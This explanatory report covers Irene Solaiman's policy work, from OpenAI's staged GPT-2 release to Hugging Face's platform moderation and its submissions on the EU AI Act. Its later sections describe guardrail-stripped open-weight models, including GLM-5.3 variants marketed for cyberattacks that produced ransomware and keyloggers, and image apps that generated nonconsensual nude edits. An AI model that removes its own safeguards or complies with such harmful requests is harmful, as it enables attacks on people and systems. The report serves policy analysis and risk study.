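# Irene Solaiman and Hugging Face's policy work on open AI models

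## The staged release of GPT-2 and Solaiman's move to Hugging Face

Irene Solaiman is an American researcher in AI and public policy who has led policy work at Hugging Face since 2022. Hugging Face runs the largest platform for sharing AI models, which people often compare to GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Three French entrepreneurs living in New York founded the company in 2016 and named it after an emoji (Fortune, 2026). NVIDIA, the chip maker that agreed in September 2026 to buy the company, counted more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications on the platform. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, a survey that Solaiman co-wrote, found that about half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular accounted for nearly half of all downloads (Hugging Face, 2026).

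A person who downloads a language model usually downloads a file of weights. The model is a very large formula that predicts the next word of a text, and the weights are the numbers in that formula, which training adjusts to improve the predictions. Researchers also call them parameters and measure a model's size by how many it has. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model or train it further on texts of their choosing, which is called fine-tuning. A company that keeps its weights private can still sell access over the internet and cut off customers who misuse the model. It loses that control once it publishes the weights.

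An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. An open-source model also comes with its code and enough information about the training data for other people to study, change and share the model, though people disagree about how much information is enough. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licenses and reviewed the field in *ATO 2026* (2026), maintains a formal definition of open-source AI and treats open weights as a separate subject. Journalists and companies often use the two terms interchangeably. The safety concern applies to both kinds of model because it comes from the weights. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) explains that such models especially worry safety advocates because users can sometimes remove the guardrails, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests.

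Solaiman first worked on this problem at OpenAI, where she was the lead author of a 2019 report on how the company released its GPT-2 model.

### Why OpenAI withheld the model

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The company had trained it only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. By comparison, the average model downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had 20.8 billion. Given an opening line, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for a page or more. But it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water, and OpenAI estimated that it produced a reasonable sample about half the time on subjects common in its training data.

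*Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains why OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. People could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI was concerned that the model would lower the cost and increase the volume. It therefore published a much smaller version, along with a paper and the code for generating text, and kept the dataset, the training code and the larger weights. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to gain time and limit the number of organizations initially able to publish an equivalent. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today."

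In that first announcement, OpenAI gave no schedule for further releases and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May, when it released the second model, OpenAI first publicly described staged release, in which a developer publishes successively larger versions of a model and studies the harms between releases. By then, the company judged that many others could already train a model of that size.

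| Date (2019) | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper and text-generating code |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

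(OpenAI's earliest posts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The models are the same.)

Between releases, OpenAI shared the unpublished versions with four outside groups, at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Its template agreement barred partners from passing the model on or using it commercially. Partners also had to report progress every four weeks and submit any paper for safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

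### What the researchers measured

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) collected the results. It lists its fifteen authors in order of contribution, with Solaiman first.

The credibility studies probably mattered most to the final decision. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain first tested stories that a person had picked as the most readable of the model's attempts to continue a New York Times article. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time and the two larger models' stories about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article. But hand-picking hides how bad the rest of the output is, and a propagandist working at scale would not have time for it, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study in October 2019 with no human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories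 with each of the three larger models from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed advertisements and similar stray text. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. Only the first increase was statistically significant, though 19 of the full model's 200 readers gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million model. The written comments are perhaps more informative than the scores. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall, although one reader of the smallest model's output objected that the story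 described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some readers suspected fake news, but none suggested that the author was not human.

OpenAI took the small gap between the two largest models' scores as a reason to publish the largest. That reasoning holds only because the 774-million-parameter model was already public. The study showed that one more release would add little risk, but a score near 7 out of 10 suggests that the text was not harmless. The evidence was also narrow, since the models generated every story from the same sentence about a single event. The researchers surveyed readers of one model after another, starting with the smallest, so some of the difference between models could reflect who happened to answer when.

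OpenAI also tested whether software could detect GPT-2's text. Its simplest detector used only the frequencies of words and word pairs. On an even mix of human and machine text, where guessing would score 50%, it was right 88% of the time for the smallest GPT-2 and 74% for the largest. Restricting GPT-2 to the 40 most likely next words at each step, a common setting that makes the output more predictable, raised those figures to 97% and 93%. OpenAI also fine-tuned another language model, RoBERTa, into a stronger detector that reached about 95% on the full GPT-2, though it needed roughly 70 English words to pass 90%. A detector trained on text generated under one setting could do no better than chance on text generated under another, but training on more varied samples helped considerably.

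Even when a detector is 95% accurate, most of the posts it flags can be written by people. Suppose that one post in a hundred on a forum comes from a machine, and that the detector errs 5% of the time in both directions. Out of 10,000 posts, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. In August OpenAI had said that a deployed system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, and in November it said that its detector could not work alone. Solaiman and colleagues put more weight on metadata, such as how quickly an account posts and how many accounts share an internet address, which platforms already used against human spammers.

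The Middlebury study is closest to the present argument about open weights because it depended on fine-tuning. Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, who study terrorism and extremism, assembled four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each, generated about 50 texts per model from a common prompt, and checked whether the vocabulary and topics matched the source. They mostly did, and the outputs formed clear clusters by ideology. There were occasional lapses. The white supremacist model once generated an argument against Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos included its opponents' arguments in order to rebut them. Fine-tuning also sharply reduced the accuracy of GROVER, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. GROVER still almost never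 misclassified human writing as machine-generated, so even a few flagged posts from one network would justify suspicion.

The experiment showed, on a small sample, that GPT-2 could generate extremist propaganda. The researchers had not yet tested whether anyone found the propaganda convincing, though they planned a survey on that. No one had found extremists actually using the model this way. OpenAI monitored public forums and saw discussion of misuse but no working tools, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that state-backed groups, which have the most skill and money, are also the hardest to observe.

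The bias tests were simpler. The team fed GPT-2 an opening phrase, collected at least 100 continuations, and sorted them by hand. The model usually made "the criminal" a man. Male victims tended to be shot or beaten, while female victims tended to suffer sexual violence. The model most often described a police suspect as "black" or "white," and it tied "God" mainly to Christianity. When given a sentence in Bangla, it tended to produce English or gibberish. Only the language result changed noticeably between the two largest models, with the full version somewhat better at staying in Bangla or a related language. Solaiman and colleagues presented these results as preliminary and noted that no standard method for measuring bias existed. Their caution is fair, since a hundred continuations of one phrase can reveal a tendency but are weak evidence of how the model behaves in use. Still, the tests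 gave users a documented warning, which OpenAI put in a model card, a short public description of a model's uses and limits.

### The case against withholding

Many researchers disliked the decision from the first day. Packt Hub collected some of their Twitter reactions. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and thwarting reproducibility. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, thought secrecy inflated the result, prevented anyone from checking it and let OpenAI talk about saving the world. In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described a split between people who considered the decision a smart precaution and those who considered it a "publicity stunt."

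Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai who had helped develop the techniques behind such models, made a more careful version of the criticism but ended up undecided. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that rebuilding the model would cost about $50,000 in rented computing for a month, perhaps double that with trial and error. A government that wanted to swing an election, which he considered the most likely serious abuse, could afford this, but small organizations, including many that might build defenses, could not. But he expected a replication to take at least a couple of months, and he thought the warning time was worth having. He compared it with computer security, where people who find a flaw are expected to help others prepare before they publish the details.

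OpenAI answered the charge of hype by saying that it had called the decision an experiment from the start, and that fields such as biotechnology had long debated what to publish. On reproducibility, it could point to the published paper, the smaller models, the sample outputs and the partnerships. None of this settles the question of motive. The publicity did have a drawback, though. OpenAI's own monitoring found early talk of misuse, and Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention had prompted much of it.

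Howard's point about who would be stopped has held up well. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers at Brown University, published theirs that month, partly to show that replication was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues themselves concluded that staged release would mainly affect attackers with low or moderate skill. By the time OpenAI released the full model on November 5, other developers had already released larger ones, and OpenAI proceeded largely to complete its test case of staged release.

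As a test, the staged release had a basic weakness because there was nothing to compare it with. Nine months passed without visible large-scale misuse. Perhaps the delay helped, or perhaps GPT-2 was too erratic to be useful to spammers, in which case releasing everything in February would have done no harm either. OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plans, but nothing led it to stop, so nobody learned what evidence would have been enough. Each stage was also irreversible. After a bad result in the months following August, OpenAI could have kept the largest model private but could not have recalled the one it had already released.

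The delay let Kreps and McCain compare the full model with its smaller versions before the public had it, and that comparison informed the decision to publish. The delay also led to some coordination, as other developers held back their own larger models or published analyses of the risks. Hugging Face was among them. In May 2019 its chief executive, Clem Delangue, published an ethical analysis of the company's new conversational AI, and the company chose not to release its large GPT-2 version.

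### From OpenAI to Hugging Face

Solaiman had come to AI from international relations and human rights, with a bachelor's degree from the University of Maryland and a master's in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School. At OpenAI she started and led the research on bias and social impact, according to Aspen Digital's *Irene Solaiman*, and later also led public policy. The GPT-2 tests had only recorded a model's biases. Her next major project there, on GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, tried to change a model's behavior to fit a stated set of values. She published this work in 2021 under the name PALMS (Process for Adapting Language Models to Society). It received a spotlight at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, according to FWD50's *Irene Solaiman (she/her)*.

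She then built AI policy at Zillow Group, the American property-listing company, before joining Hugging Face in 2022. The first policy post listed on her Hugging Face profile, dated August 1 of that year, is a comment on a US plan for shared AI research computing. Hugging Face's list of policy papers gives her title as Head of Global Policy in November 2023, when she testified before a committee of the British House of Lords. According to the Wikipedia article *Irene Solaiman*, she has been Chief Policy Officer since 2025.

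Hugging Face says its researchers and engineers do its policy work together, outside any communications or government-affairs department. This suited Solaiman, whose first large policy document, the 2019 GPT-2 report, was full of experiments. The report's first recommendation was that the field build frameworks for weighing the benefits of a release against its harms, because she and her co-authors had found this so hard to do before publication. At Hugging Face, she wrote such a framework herself, replacing the choice between open and closed with six levels of release.

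## Solaiman's framework for degrees of openness

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the ways of releasing an AI model into six levels, from closed to open. At each level, Solaiman considered how much outsiders could learn about a system and how much control its developer kept. She drew her examples from systems publicized between 2018 and 2022 and classified each by how it was first released, so GPT-2 counts as a staged release even though anyone can download it today. Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models, funded the research.

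| Level | Example | What outsiders can inspect | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Gopher, a DeepMind language model | Whatever the developer chooses to show | Everything |
| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 | Each version as it comes out | The timing of the next version |
| Hosted | Midjourney, an image generator | Responses to what they type | Filters, monitoring and user accounts |
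| Cloud or API | GPT-3 at its launch | Responses to large automated tests, sometimes fine-tuning | The same, plus limits on the number of requests |
| Downloadable | OPT-175B, a Meta language model | The weights, but not every other component | Who may download it, and the license |
| Fully open | BLOOM, a multilingual language model | Weights, data, code and documentation | Little beyond the license |

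When a system is fully closed, the public sees only the results the developer chooses to show. Solaiman noted that a company might show pictures of animals and human silhouettes, for instance, from which outsiders can learn very little about how an image generator depicts people. Hosted access lets anyone try the model through a web page or an app. An API gives more access because a customer's own program can send requests to the developer's servers, so a researcher can run thousands of tests. Researchers tested the GPT-3 models this way to work out their sizes, which OpenAI had not released.

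People who download the weights can study the model directly and adapt it, but they can also disable its content filters without the developer knowing. A fully open release adds the remaining components, including the training data. BigScience, a community of more than 1,000 researchers, developed BLOOM this way.

A developer who offers hosted, API or downloadable access can also approve each user individually, which is called gating. Solaiman considered gating unreliable for downloads, since an approved user can send the file to someone else, but she still thought it was a worthwhile barrier. She did not recommend any one level of openness. A closed system makes misuse easier to stop but lets a few rich companies decide how the technology behaves and who may examine it.

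Solaiman also plotted the systems by date. Developers mostly published their models until GPT-2's staged release, and restrictions became more common afterward. Language models with fewer than 6 billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Google and DeepMind accounted for the most closed systems, and OpenAI most often chose something in between. The most open developers were small organizations with openness as a founding principle, such as EleutherAI, a research collective. The survey was not exhaustive and left out fine-tuned models.

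The paper ends with safety controls and the investments needed to support them. Developers can document a model's data and known flaws, limit how much each user generates, filter requests, and write fixed answers to dangerous questions. They can watermark outputs, build detectors, encrypt the weights, or fine-tune the model to behave better. They can also pay people to find faults, require accounts, and forbid certain uses in the license. Solaiman did not expect any single control to be enough. Some controls stop working once someone downloads the model. Developers can't limit how much a user generates with a private copy, and they will struggle to enforce a license if they can't see how people use the model. Documentation and safety training come with the weights, but users can ignore the documentation and sometimes undo the training.

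### Availability and access

The link between model size and secrecy soon weakened. By early 2025 Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, although few people owned a machine that could run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguished whether a model is available, meaning its developer has released it, from whether it is accessible, meaning people can use it in practice. Solaiman's co-authors included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and people from Hugging Face and EleutherAI, though authorship did not imply agreement with every point.

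Access depends on resources, technical usability and utility. Llama 3.1 shows how resources can limit access. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 405 gigabytes, while NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the model needs at least eight of these chips, which cost $200,000 at about $25,000 each, excluding servers. At its original precision of two bytes per parameter, and with the longest inputs it accepts, the model needs 12 chips, which cost $300,000. Smaller models cost far less to run. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published reduced versions of its R1 model, and the one with 8 billion parameters could run on a personal computer.

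Technical usability covers the software and skill a person needs to use a model. Almost anyone can use a chat page, but running downloaded weights requires setting up software. Technical usability also includes the ability to fine-tune, which some companies offer for closed models through an API. Fine-tuning can weaken a closed model's guardrails too, even when the customer does not intend it.

Utility means that the model can do what a particular person needs, for example in their language. Meta listed eight languages for Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek listed dozens for V3. Both models were open-weight, but someone who writes in Swahili might therefore have had more use for V3. The same model might also have been more useful to a scammer who speaks Swahili. Solaiman and colleagues paired nearly every benefit in the paper with a risk of this kind.

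The two papers can lead to quite different views of the same models, such as Kimi and those behind ChatGPT. Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, while OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's models private but lets people use the chat page for free. Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would fill 1,000 gigabytes, or about 1,200 with the extra 20% that Solaiman and colleagues allow for running a model. Running it would take 15 H100 chips, which cost about $375,000 at early 2025 prices.

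On the 2023 scale, Kimi is downloadable and ChatGPT is hosted. This makes Kimi better for research, because outsiders can study its weights, but riskier, because Moonshot cannot monitor private copies. The 2025 paper complicates both conclusions. Many university groups could not afford the hardware to run Kimi, so fewer researchers benefit than one might expect from an "open" model. ChatGPT is closed but far easier to use, including for attackers with no technical background. Solaiman and colleagues cited reports that people had used early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard to write malicious code.

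However, the purchase price of the chips overstates the barrier to misusing Kimi. An attacker can rent them by the hour, which Solaiman and colleagues noted is often more practical. OpenAI probably attracts more would-be abusers than Moonshot, but it can close their accounts. Moonshot's abusers are likely to be more skilled, and it cannot cut them off from weights they already have. Neither paper provides a way to compare these dangers or measures marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. A developer could use the papers as a checklist before a release but would need other grounds for deciding whether to go ahead.

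### Problems with a single scale

Solaiman acknowledged in 2023 that the gradient did not fully capture the many components of a release. A developer makes separate decisions about data, code, weights and licenses. It may share the weights but not the training data, which can contain private or copyrighted text. Licenses also differ among models with published weights. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, published the weights of both smaller and larger Qwen2 models, but gave the smaller ones permissive licenses and the larger ones stricter terms. Even BLOOM, one of Solaiman's main examples of a fully open system, has a license that restricts how people may use it.

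The six levels also do not all measure the same thing. Staged release is a schedule, and the stages can involve any kind of access. OpenAI made each GPT-2 model downloadable in turn, while Stability AI began the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with a hosted version. *Beyond Release* fixes much of this by considering data, code, weights, documentation and licenses separately. But it has about two dozen variables, so comparing two releases quickly is much harder.

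The more serious problem is that a developer cannot reverse the publication of weights, and the order of the levels does not show this. Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a language model, within three days of its release because people had pointed out risks such as disinformation. Stability AI had planned to release the weights of Stable Diffusion after a period of hosted access, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release began, so it could no longer withdraw the model. Solaiman concluded that developers need better protection against leaks during a staged release. That is sensible, but it does not help once weights are public, whether they were leaked or released by choice.

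Removing a model from a popular website can still reduce its reach. In 2022 Hugging Face removed GPT-4chan, a model that imitated posts on the forum 4chan, a case Solaiman and colleagues cited. But removal can prompt people to save copies. In 2025 Civitai, another site for sharing models, announced a ban on models of real people, some of which had been used to make pornography without those people's consent. Users organized on the chat service Discord to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

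Both of Solaiman's papers mention that developers cannot monitor downloaded models, but the gradient would be more useful if it clearly separated the releases that a developer can withdraw from those that it cannot. In a gradual release, developers need to have learned enough before publishing the weights.

### Hugging Face's own controls

Solaiman wrote the gradient mainly for developers deciding how to release their own systems. Hugging Face has a different problem, because its users can also upload altered copies of models that someone else released. It relies mainly on a content policy, gated downloads and model documentation.

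Hugging Face updated its content policy in June 2023, with consent as a central value. It said in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) that it would encourage users and model authors to settle disputes themselves and intervene "only when necessary." By May 2026 the policy banned content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices," as well as content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, part of an archive of companies' terms. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and ConductAtlas notes that the company can also act case by case on models outside the listed categories. Users can flag models for review. Hugging Face says it considers a model's origin, how its developers have handled it, and how people have used it. Use must be difficult to judge when people run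 the models on their own computers.

Model authors, not Hugging Face, decide whether to gate a download. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, gating is off by default. When an author turns it on, anyone who shares their username and email address gets access, unless the author chooses to review each request. Meta reviews requests for its Llama models, and this can take a few days, according to its page on Hugging Face. An author can also block a user later, but this does not delete the copy on the user's computer. Documentation is an even weaker control. Authors are supposed to use model cards to warn users, but they can just as easily advertise there that a model will answer anything.

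Many authors advertise that their models' guardrails have been removed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for Transformer, reported that in July 2026 the platform had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating this. Many were still there in November. The July total equals about 0.2% of the 3.27 million public models that Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported for late November. That small share is not much comfort, since a single capable model can serve any number of attackers, but the tags do not show how many people use the models, or for what.

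A model without guardrails does not necessarily break Hugging Face's content policy, because its author may not have designed it for attacks. But some authors openly say that they did. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, a capable open-weight model, that its uploader, Audnai, had marketed for offensive cyber operations. In November, Audnai still had another GLM-5.3 model on the site and claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A third version had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what a person types) in tests, according to its creators. That model seems to violate the policy's ban on content that attempts to generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker asked Hugging Face why it had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and not others, but the company did not respond.

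Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September. The model wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and in a separate test it complied with every harmful request once researchers had removed its safety restrictions. Software makers have often fixed known flaws already, so the exploits mainly threaten people who have not updated their browsers. Models without guardrails also have legitimate uses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing guardrails, claims that most of the demand comes from research, and Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that security professionals can use such models to investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*).

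Woodward also pointed out that determined criminals could remove the guardrails themselves, but said that offering finished models to everyone is different. Solaiman's own distinction between availability and access supports his point. GLM-5.3's weights are already public, so Hugging Face cannot make them unavailable by deleting altered versions. But it can make altered versions harder to find and use, which most hinders attackers who lack the skill to make their own.

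Hugging Face has much more control over Spaces, the part of its platform where people use AI apps in a web browser without downloading anything. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics gave nine leading image-editing apps an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked for a topless version. Seven produced one. The researchers had used an AI-generated picture to minimize harm and had not tried to trick the apps. A July 30 letter to the company, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, cited the result alongside the content policy. Hugging Face can take an app offline whenever it chooses, so the impossibility of recalling weights was not the problem here. On August 5 AI Forensics added that it had built a prototype that found such apps automatically.

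## Hugging Face's submissions on the EU AI Act and US policy

Hugging Face lists 18 responses to US federal agencies' requests for comment between June 2022 and March 2026, and others to Congress, the EU and Britain. Comparing a few of them with the eventual decisions shows where the company got what it wanted. It is much harder to tell whether the company was the reason, because other organizations usually made similar requests, and sometimes the government's draft already contained what they asked for.

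### The AI Act's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. The original proposal covered finished systems, so it did not apply to a model published on its own unless someone built that model into a high-risk product. In 2023 the European Parliament added an article on "foundation models," large models that other people adapt to many tasks. Hugging Face thought volunteer projects could not comply with this article.

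That July, the company objected in joint comments with GitHub, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, the dataset group LAION and the advocacy group Open Future. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* described the biggest obstacle as a mandatory quality management system, which requires a definite product and staff who know the law. A project that trains its model on a borrowed supercomputer also can't measure its energy use, because only the machine's operator has the figures. The Parliament wanted developers to keep documentation for ten years, but it was unclear who would do this in an informal group of volunteers, which EleutherAI had been for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

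The six organizations accepted baseline duties on data governance, technical documentation, transparency and risk assessment for every foundation model on the market, including open ones. They wanted to limit the heavier duties to models that companies deployed commercially or that passed a threshold, which a new AI Office would set and review.

The Act became law in August 2024 and calls these models general-purpose AI models. Their developers must write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open-source developers from the documentation and information duties, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, open-source developers outside the EU also do not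 need to appoint a representative there.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a license that lets people use, change and share the model. The developer does not have to publish the training data. A developer that charges for the model loses the exemption, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

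| Request in July 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | A recital, or explanatory passage, gives examples, but the articles have no definition |
| Keep sharing through public repositories outside the Act | Partly granted: a recital states that such sharing is not in itself monetization |
| Create an AI Office | Granted |
| Let researchers test systems in real-world conditions | Refused |
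| Baseline duties for all models and heavier ones above a threshold | Granted, with an extra exemption for open-source models |

The outcome looks good for the six organizations, though it is limited evidence of their influence. The Parliament's draft already included the AI Office and helpful passages on public repositories, and the comments asked negotiators to keep and improve them. On technical documentation, open-source developers got more than the group had requested, so either someone else was pushing harder or the legislators had their own reasons. The request on real-world testing, which failed, would have been better evidence of influence because it meant changing the Parliament's text.

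The exemption also had critics. *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source?* (Morrison, 2023) cited an AI expert who considered open source incompatible with safe deployment because nobody can easily take responsibility for misuse. The legislators partly agreed about the most powerful models.

### The compute threshold

The exemption does not apply to models that pose a systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if they release the models under an open-source license. Reporting incidents could be difficult for open-weight developers, who can't see what people do with private copies.

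The Act presumes a systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. There is a common way to estimate this number:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each one, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or about 8 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold, so Meta can't rely on the exemption even though it published the weights.

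The smaller model may not be covered by the rules at all. Commission guidelines from July 2025 use 10²³ operations as a rough threshold for whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The consultation draft had used 10²², which would have included the 7-billion-parameter model. This was one of several changes made after the consultation, which Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares point by point. Hugging Face had sent a response that May, but so had others, and the change alone does not show whose comments influenced it.

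The guidelines also cover people who modify someone else's model, as many Hugging Face users do. They may become responsible for the new version, as its provider, if they use more than a third of the original training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a third of the compute means a third of the tokens, or about 670 billion for the 7-billion-parameter model. Removing a model's guardrails takes far less training, so someone who uploads an uncensored copy will rarely become a provider under this test, even if the copy is dangerous.

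Hugging Face objects to thresholds that rest on one number. In a response to the US government, Hugging Face (2024) argued that training compute is a poor guide to a model's abilities and that developers will adapt to any fixed limit. Hugging Face (2025) claimed that models with 2 billion parameters could do what had required more than 100 billion two years earlier. That would cut compute by a factor of 50 if the amount of training text stayed the same, but the real saving is often smaller because developers tend to train small models on more text. But regulators can estimate compute before a model's release, and the company conceded that tests of models' abilities were not yet reliable enough to replace compute as a measure. It proposed starting with voluntary reporting, which would not have bound the developers who most needed supervision.

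### The code of practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts began drafting in 2024. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the safety section applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, while the copyright section applies to developers of all general-purpose models. Hugging Face took part in the drafting and published comments on each of the first three drafts. It mostly welcomed the sections on transparency and copyright, but worried that small developers would struggle to write a copyright policy for models that people might use in many countries.

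Hugging Face's main objection was to the list of systemic risks that developers would have to assess. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; loss of control over AI; automated AI research; and large-scale discrimination. In *EU AI Act* (2024), Hugging Face accepted that cyberattacks and discrimination had some basis in known harms. It considered the weapons risk remote and loss of control speculative, and thought that manipulation depended too much on context to measure in a model alone. It also argued that automated research was not a harm in itself.

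The company suspected that the drafters had chosen these categories because the largest developers already had safety plans for them. It wanted more attention to accidents, such as a worldwide outage caused by faulty AI-written code, which it compared to the 2024 computer crashes caused by a defective CrowdStrike security update. It also proposed categories for leaks of personal data and for abuse that AI makes easier, such as searching terabytes of files for passwords and security flaws. Under its proposal, independent researchers would study these risks, perhaps under the AI Office's scientific panel, and developers would provide the information and apply the findings. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, similarly objected that the draft placed discrimination last and treated it too narrowly (CDT, 2024).

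The third draft, in March 2025, cut the required list to cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. This removed automated research, as Hugging Face would have wanted, but also discrimination. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) supported keeping cyberattacks, where developers could describe and measure specific harms. It asked the drafters to move the other three to an optional list at least until a review two years later, and called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. It also rejected the official expectation that only 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk, because small teams were increasingly matching the best systems by building on open ones.

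Hugging Face's argument about small teams is the stronger one. If nobody agrees on how to test for a risk, a rich company can still produce a long report about it, while a volunteer project may not know what would satisfy the regulator. That is a reason to develop better tests or help small developers, but it does not make the risk less likely. Hugging Face quoted a study that found no immediate biological risk from current models, but the same passage called for more work on how future models could increase that risk. A code that developers must follow for two years has to cover some of those future models. The drafters evidently agreed, and the final code of July 2025 kept all four risks on the required list.

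Hugging Face therefore lost on this central point. It had also complained that the third draft discouraged developers from sharing their evaluations and limited disclosure of energy use and some test results to national authorities, so companies building on a model would not see them. The third draft did address one smaller concern by excusing open-source models without systemic risk from the standard documentation format, which the company had called redundant for them.

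In late 2026 the exemption and the 10²⁵ threshold still apply. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later. Developers whose models were already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to publish their training summaries, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Meta declined to sign the voluntary code but is still subject to the Act.

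### Marginal risk and the NTIA inquiry

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, asked for comments on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. Much of the discussion concerned marginal risk. Stanford HAI (2024), a research institute at Stanford University, defined this as the risk open weights add compared with closed models and existing technology such as search engines. If an attacker could already find instructions with a search engine, an open model that repeats them adds little risk.

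According to Hugging Face's response, open weights would be riskier than an API only if the attacker needed a kind of fine-tuning that the API does not offer, a filter could easily recognize the harmful output, and the closed model's safeguards could withstand simple tricks. A fraudulent email can look exactly like an ordinary business email, so a closed provider may not catch it either. Ransomware is easier to recognize, so an open model could add real risk by enabling an attack that a closed provider would have stopped.

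This test is useful, but its results change over time. In 2024 people could often get around closed models' guardrails with prompts, so open weights looked only slightly worse. As closed providers get better at blocking ransomware requests, the marginal risk of an unguarded open model rises even if the model stays the same. Marginal risk can also fall, because each new open model becomes part of the existing technology against which people judge the next one. A series of small increases can therefore add up to a large one. OpenAI relied on this kind of comparison in the last step of its GPT-2 release.

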